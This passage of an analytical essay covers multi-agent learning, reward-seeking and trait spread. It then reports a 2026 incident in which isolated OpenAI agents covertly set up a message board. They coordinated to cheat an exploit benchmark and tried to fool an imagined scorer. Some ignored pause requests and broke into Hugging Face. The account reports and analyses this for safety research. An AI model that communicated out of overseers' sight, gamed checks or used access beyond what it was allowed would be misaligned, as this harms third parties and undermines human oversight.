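Agents that communicate can change their actions together. If two robots with a shared reward are stuck carrying boxes, one believable message proposing the crate would be enough to make them switch. The same message wouldn't work in a single round between robots rewarded for their own results, since each would do better by promising to go to the crate and then carrying boxes. Communication can free a group from an inferior mode, but it can just as easily help the group act together against its designer.

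Language-model agents can also reason about what other agents want. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem covers learners whose adjustments ignore the others' payoffs, so it doesn't apply to an agent that works out those payoffs from a description of the task. This removes an obstacle to reaching equilibrium, but the agents may still not reach one, or may reach a bad one.

Finally, developers often stop updating a model's weights before they deploy it, but the model can still respond to what it reads. A language-model swindler could read that a district had closed and choose another. If training had taught the swindlers to reason about their takings, the group might go on climbing its old potential with fixed weights, but it would not if they had learned a list of good districts instead.

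### Does aligning each part align the whole?

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that making each language-model agent conform to human values does not by itself make the whole system conform to them. They want guarantees about the whole system, including that its agents interpret one another consistently. For instance, self-driving cars warned to slow down because of road conditions may each interpret the warning differently. The order in which agents speak can also change a joint plan, even if nothing else changes.

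Hu and colleagues point out that common tests, such as filters for toxic language, measure one agent at a time and can miss cases where locally optimal behaviour is bad for the whole system. They reviewed ten kinds of application, from software development to financial trading, and found that none had safeguards against hostile behaviour. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't test whether the guarantees they propose would work.

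The theory of learning automata supports their main claim in a strict form. Two robots with difference rewards, which are perfectly aligned, can still settle on the boxes. In the timber game, the simplest automata respond only to their own wages, yet they come within 2 per cent of the best total. Aligning the parts is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a good result, although good results from misaligned parts depend on the numbers happening to be favourable.

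Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, goes further and treats agents in general as composite. In the 2025 essay *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency*, he describes an agent as a coalition of subagents that partly cooperate and partly compete, and that may consist of smaller subagents. If the coalition combines its members' goals by maximizing a weighted sum, the members have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one member prefers plan X by 3 points and another prefers plan Y by 2. If both report honestly, the coalition chooses X, but the second member can change the result by claiming to prefer Y by 4. Ngo therefore looks for procedures that give members no reason to misrepresent their goals, much as Chang and colleagues' auction is meant to make truthful bids worthwhile.

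This account fits groups that can negotiate. The swindlers form something like a coalition once they agree to pool their takings or to pay someone to stay away. Before that, the group's moves increase a potential function that isn't any member's goal, since nobody receives the 470 roubles. Both a negotiated goal and a potential function can predict what a group will do, but the members have a reason to defend only the negotiated goal.

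A sceptic could object that neither the potential nor the idea of a collective goal adds anything to a description of the parts. The potential is calculated from the individual rewards, and anyone who knows every learner's reward and learning rule can predict everything the group will do, including in games without a potential. Talk of a collective goal may also lead people to expect foresight or persistence that the group doesn't have.

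The objection is right about what exists, but the shorter description can leave out a great deal without losing accuracy. To calculate the potential of the district game, we need only the number of swindlers in each district, and one figure replaces almost 900 million separate equilibria. This works only where the potential predicts correctly. Once learning stops, or in a game like matching pennies, we have to describe the parts individually again.

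In practice we may know little about the parts, and we can't always learn more from the group's results. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that two systems can have identical agents and the same distribution of rewards, even though one agent's choices affect the expected reward in only one of them. For example, suppose each system has two agents that each toss a coin. The first system earns 1 if agent 1 gets heads, and the second earns 1 if agent 2 does. Both succeed half the time, so we can't tell from the rewards alone which agent matters.

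### Traits that spread without a reward

The learning equation also shows how a group could come to behave in a way nobody rewarded. Let z_q be 1 if action q displays some trait, such as leaving notes for others, and 0 if it doesn't. Let Z be the probability that a learner's next action displays the trait.

1. Z is the sum of p_q z_q over all actions.
2. Each p_q changes at the rate p_q(h_q − h̄), where h_q is the average reward for action q and h̄ is the learner's current average reward.
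3. Z therefore changes at the rate Σ p_q z_q(h_q − h̄).
4. This equals the average of z times h, minus the average of z times the average of h, which is the covariance between the trait and the reward.

Biologists know this relation as part of the Price equation. It implies that a trait becomes more common whenever it tends to occur with reward, even if the trait does not help cause the reward.

Suppose an agent's runs are of four kinds, and only careful work affects the reward:

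| Kind of run | Share at the start | Average reward | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, leaves notes | 15% | 0.8 | 50% |
| Careful, no notes | 15% | 0.8 | 50% |
| Careless, leaves notes | 10% | 0.4 | 0% |
| Careless, no notes | 60% | 0.4 | 0% |

On the smooth path, note-leaving rises from 25 to 50 per cent because it was more common in careful runs. It stops there because all the remaining runs earn the same reward.

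*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small simulated learner trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers varied the correlation between that quality and a separate trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation closely matched these changes. The trait could not spread if no available action displayed it.

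In a group, helpful behaviour might spread in the same way. Suppose agents that discover a shared file usually both read it and add to it, and that adding helps only the other agents. Training that rewards each agent separately would still make both behaviours more common, as long as they occur together and reading raises the agent's own reward more than adding lowers it. Helpful behaviour that isn't paired with a self-serving one could even become less common. Under GRPO, if one of eight attempts at a problem enables another to succeed, the average reward rises by 0.125 and the helper's relative reward falls by the same amount.

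This mathematics doesn't require a potential, so it applies even to learners that cycle. But the covariance describes only what is becoming more common at a given moment. In matching pennies, it changes sign whenever the other robot's probability of going to the crate crosses one half.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. One trait of special interest is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward instead of just doing things that have earned it. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough diversity it can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. An intuitive reason is that a habit suited to one task is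 reinforced only on that task, whereas reasoning about reward can be reinforced on all of them.

Reward-seeking matters for composite systems because it could make the training game continue in deployment. Agents that reason about their own rewards can keep responding to them after their weights stop changing, and may also respond to rewards that don't exist.

### A message board among isolated agents

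In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. Their task came from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way.

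Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up the work and developed conventions for claiming tasks, pausing work and vetoing plans. One agent became a major coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

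Within hours, most of the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they tried to satisfy that check. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented the check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings. An automaton could not make this mistake, because it responds only to rewards it has received. The agents were acting on beliefs about reward, so their behaviour would have been hard to predict from the rewards they actually faced.

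The group's behaviour meets parts of Dennett's test. When one line of attack opened up, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents METR counted as active on the board at the time quickly joined it. Projects also outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed much of the work.

Some agents also took risks that an agent concerned only with its own score would have avoided. Suppose an experiment lowers the volunteer's chance of success by 0.1 and raises the chances of 1,000 others by 0.001 each. The group gains 0.9 successes on average, but the volunteer is worse off. METR found many agents that volunteered, and did not notice any that left the experiments to others and benefited from the results.

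Individual goals still explain a good deal of the agents' behavior. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, and the coordinators looked for agents with little budget left, so the volunteers often thought they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of the riskier experiments abandoned its own version shortly before submitting because it thought the risk to its task was too great.

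METR also had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

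Nearly all of them were therefore seeking something that could help with their own tasks. Agents with the same problem had much the same interests, like learners with a shared reward, and could work together without any other goal. The figures are rough because METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives more weight to the agents' influence on one another. It reports that agents adopted goals from their peers and that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked for what they called the "swarm". In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval with a six-minute deadline. But the group was far from unified. Agents interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and a few refused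 to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

Events before the attack show why it is hard to decide whether the goal belonged to the group. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software system and erased an earlier message board, but agents in new runs had another one by July 8. METR found that agents set up two boards about five hours apart, and that the agent behind the second was unaware of the first. Copies of the same model were evidently likely to have the same idea in the same situation. The board could therefore return without any group surviving to rebuild it, even though its return looks like a group finding a new route to its goal after someone blocked the old one.

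Neither account settles how the behaviour arose. METR did not investigate its origins in training because they were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from training in which agents were allowed to work together, and reports that it became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Training may have reinforced the communication directly, or the communication may have spread because it occurred alongside something else that earned reward. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare the rewards of training runs with and without such messages, then change the messages while holding the rest of the agent's behaviour fixed.

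The evidence has other limits. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's main set of records came from a search for those that had used the board, so the high participation rates don't apply to the agents as a whole. METR also relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read the records. These copies made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of their efforts to alter records were aimed at the imagined scorer.

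A later OpenAI test gives more direct evidence about how stable the agents' aims were. The company measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. If the model had been pursuing a goal regardless of its circumstances, the rate would not have changed so much. However, the test measured a model's own tendency to break in, not what 1,200 agents would do once they had found one another.
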